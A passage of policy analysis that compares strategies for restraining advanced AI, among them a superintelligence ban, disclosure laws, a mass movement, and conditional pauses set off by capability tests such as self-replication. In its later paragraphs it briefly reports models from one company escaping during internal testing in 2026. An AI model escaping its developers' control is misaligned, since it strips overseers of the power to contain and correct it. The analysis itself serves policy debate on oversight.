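Legislators face different risks. Sanders is 85 and would not face voters again until 2030. A Democrat running for president in 2028 has more to gain, because primary voters may care more about AI than the general public does. Cappelletti reports that several possible candidates hurried to publish AI plans in September. A member from a closely divided district has the least reason to go first.

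### The same attacks on three other strategies

Advocates could also lobby privately for disclosure laws, build a mass movement around harms people already feel, or seek a pause that starts only when a model fails a test. The ratings below are judgements about how much damage each attack would do.

| | Ban on superintelligence | Disclosure law won in private | Movement on everyday harms | Pause triggered by tests |
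|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It outlaws today's AI" | Strong, as drafted | Weak | Weak, except against bans on data centres | Weak until a current model fails |
| "China will not stop" | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate, then strong once the pause starts |
| "We would lose the benefits" | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak until the pause starts |
| "The advocates are alarmists or self-interested" | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
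| Likeliest way to fail | Congress or the president rejects it | An official rewrites it in private | A smaller law satisfies the supporters | Companies weaken or game the tests |

A disclosure law survives the public attacks because it requires so little. Its weakness is that few voters know what it contains, as the RAISE Act's sponsors found when Hochul replaced their text. It also lets a company build superintelligence as long as it publishes a plan.

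The everyday-harms strategy is already under way. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that Casar has urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with workers against billionaires. That message fits the experimental findings on jobs and children. But a smaller law might satisfy most of the supporters, as the 1963 treaty did, so the organisers would have to tie each demand to testing or to the ban from the start, for instance by demanding one agency that handles both children's safety and dangerous capabilities.

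### Whether to build a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that advocates should not build a mass movement, because people who join one commit to specific demands and feel betrayed when the leaders change them. AI policy has to change often because the technology does. His example of an outdated demand is a training threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said was already basically unworkable. A year later Sanders and Casar put that number in their bill.

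He also argues that a movement against AI risk could not tell whether it was succeeding. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, which helps them stay focused on safety as they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Causes with more obvious appeal, such as inequality or the environment, would gradually take over the movement. The anger at data centres in 2026, little of which was about dangerous models, partly supports his argument.

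Leicht also worries about credibility. He thinks the Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws in July 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had organised the opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured. He accepts that a radical group can make moderates look reasonable, but only if people can tell the two apart, which is difficult when both depend on the same funders. He prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency, and his model is Encode, which has its base among young people.

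Two months after Leicht's essay appeared, while the movement was still small, David Sacks attacked the funding of research and expert groups, and OpenAI subpoenaed Encode despite its narrow focus. Staying out of mass politics did not protect either kind of group, so avoiding the charge is a weaker reason for restraint than Leicht supposed. His warning about shifting demands holds up better.

Campaigners for a pause reject the idea that the public cannot handle the subject. Holly Elmore, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that a pause is a clear demand that is hard to misinterpret in harmful ways, and that companies should have to show that their products are safe. She also thinks public pressure helps people negotiating inside government by making their requests look moderate. Skocpol's account of the 2009 climate bill supports this point, because the bill's negotiators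 had no organised supporters behind them.

The demand is less clear than Elmore suggests, though. On the day of the announcement, many readers thought Sanders's pause on advanced systems was a halt to all AI development. A short demand spreads easily, but opponents can fill in the details it leaves out.

### Pauses triggered by tests

In 2023, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a middle course called a conditional pause. Regulators would test models against an agreed danger threshold, with a margin for error. If a model reached the threshold, its developer would have to stop improving it until the developer could show that the danger would not arise. One possible threshold was the ability to do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks a model would need to copy itself and survive on its own.

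Shah argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. It might also last longer, because people would have seen stronger evidence of danger. Most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so a conditional pause should attract wider support than a ban on everything above a certain size. It would also be easier to pass, since no company would have to stop anything it was already doing.

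He conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game, and that a conditional one might start too late. He also opposed using mass pressure to win a pause. He thought companies under such pressure would do whatever looked safe to the public, which might crowd out the technical work that makes systems safer. He also thought the resulting controversy could leave governments unable to act.

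David Manheim, who wanted governments to commit to a pause starting in about two years, replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so politicians have to begin before the danger arrives. He was willing to make the pause conditional. He also expected the remaining warning signs to appear within two years, so Shah's pause might have started sooner than his own.

Three years later, Shah's argument that nobody would have to give anything up looks weaker. After the OpenAI escape in July 2026, current systems might already meet a threshold that seemed distant in 2023. Companies would then say that a conditional pause outlaws today's AI, as they would say of the Sanders bill, and would lobby to raise the threshold. Congress would be wise to set the threshold in law before any company's model reaches it, and to let an independent body lower it but not raise it.

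The activities a rule covers matter as much as its threshold. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they complied with a federal testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they escaped, so a rule that took effect only at deployment would probably have come too late. A pause would also have to cover training and internal use, and officials would need access to companies' test results before any product existed.
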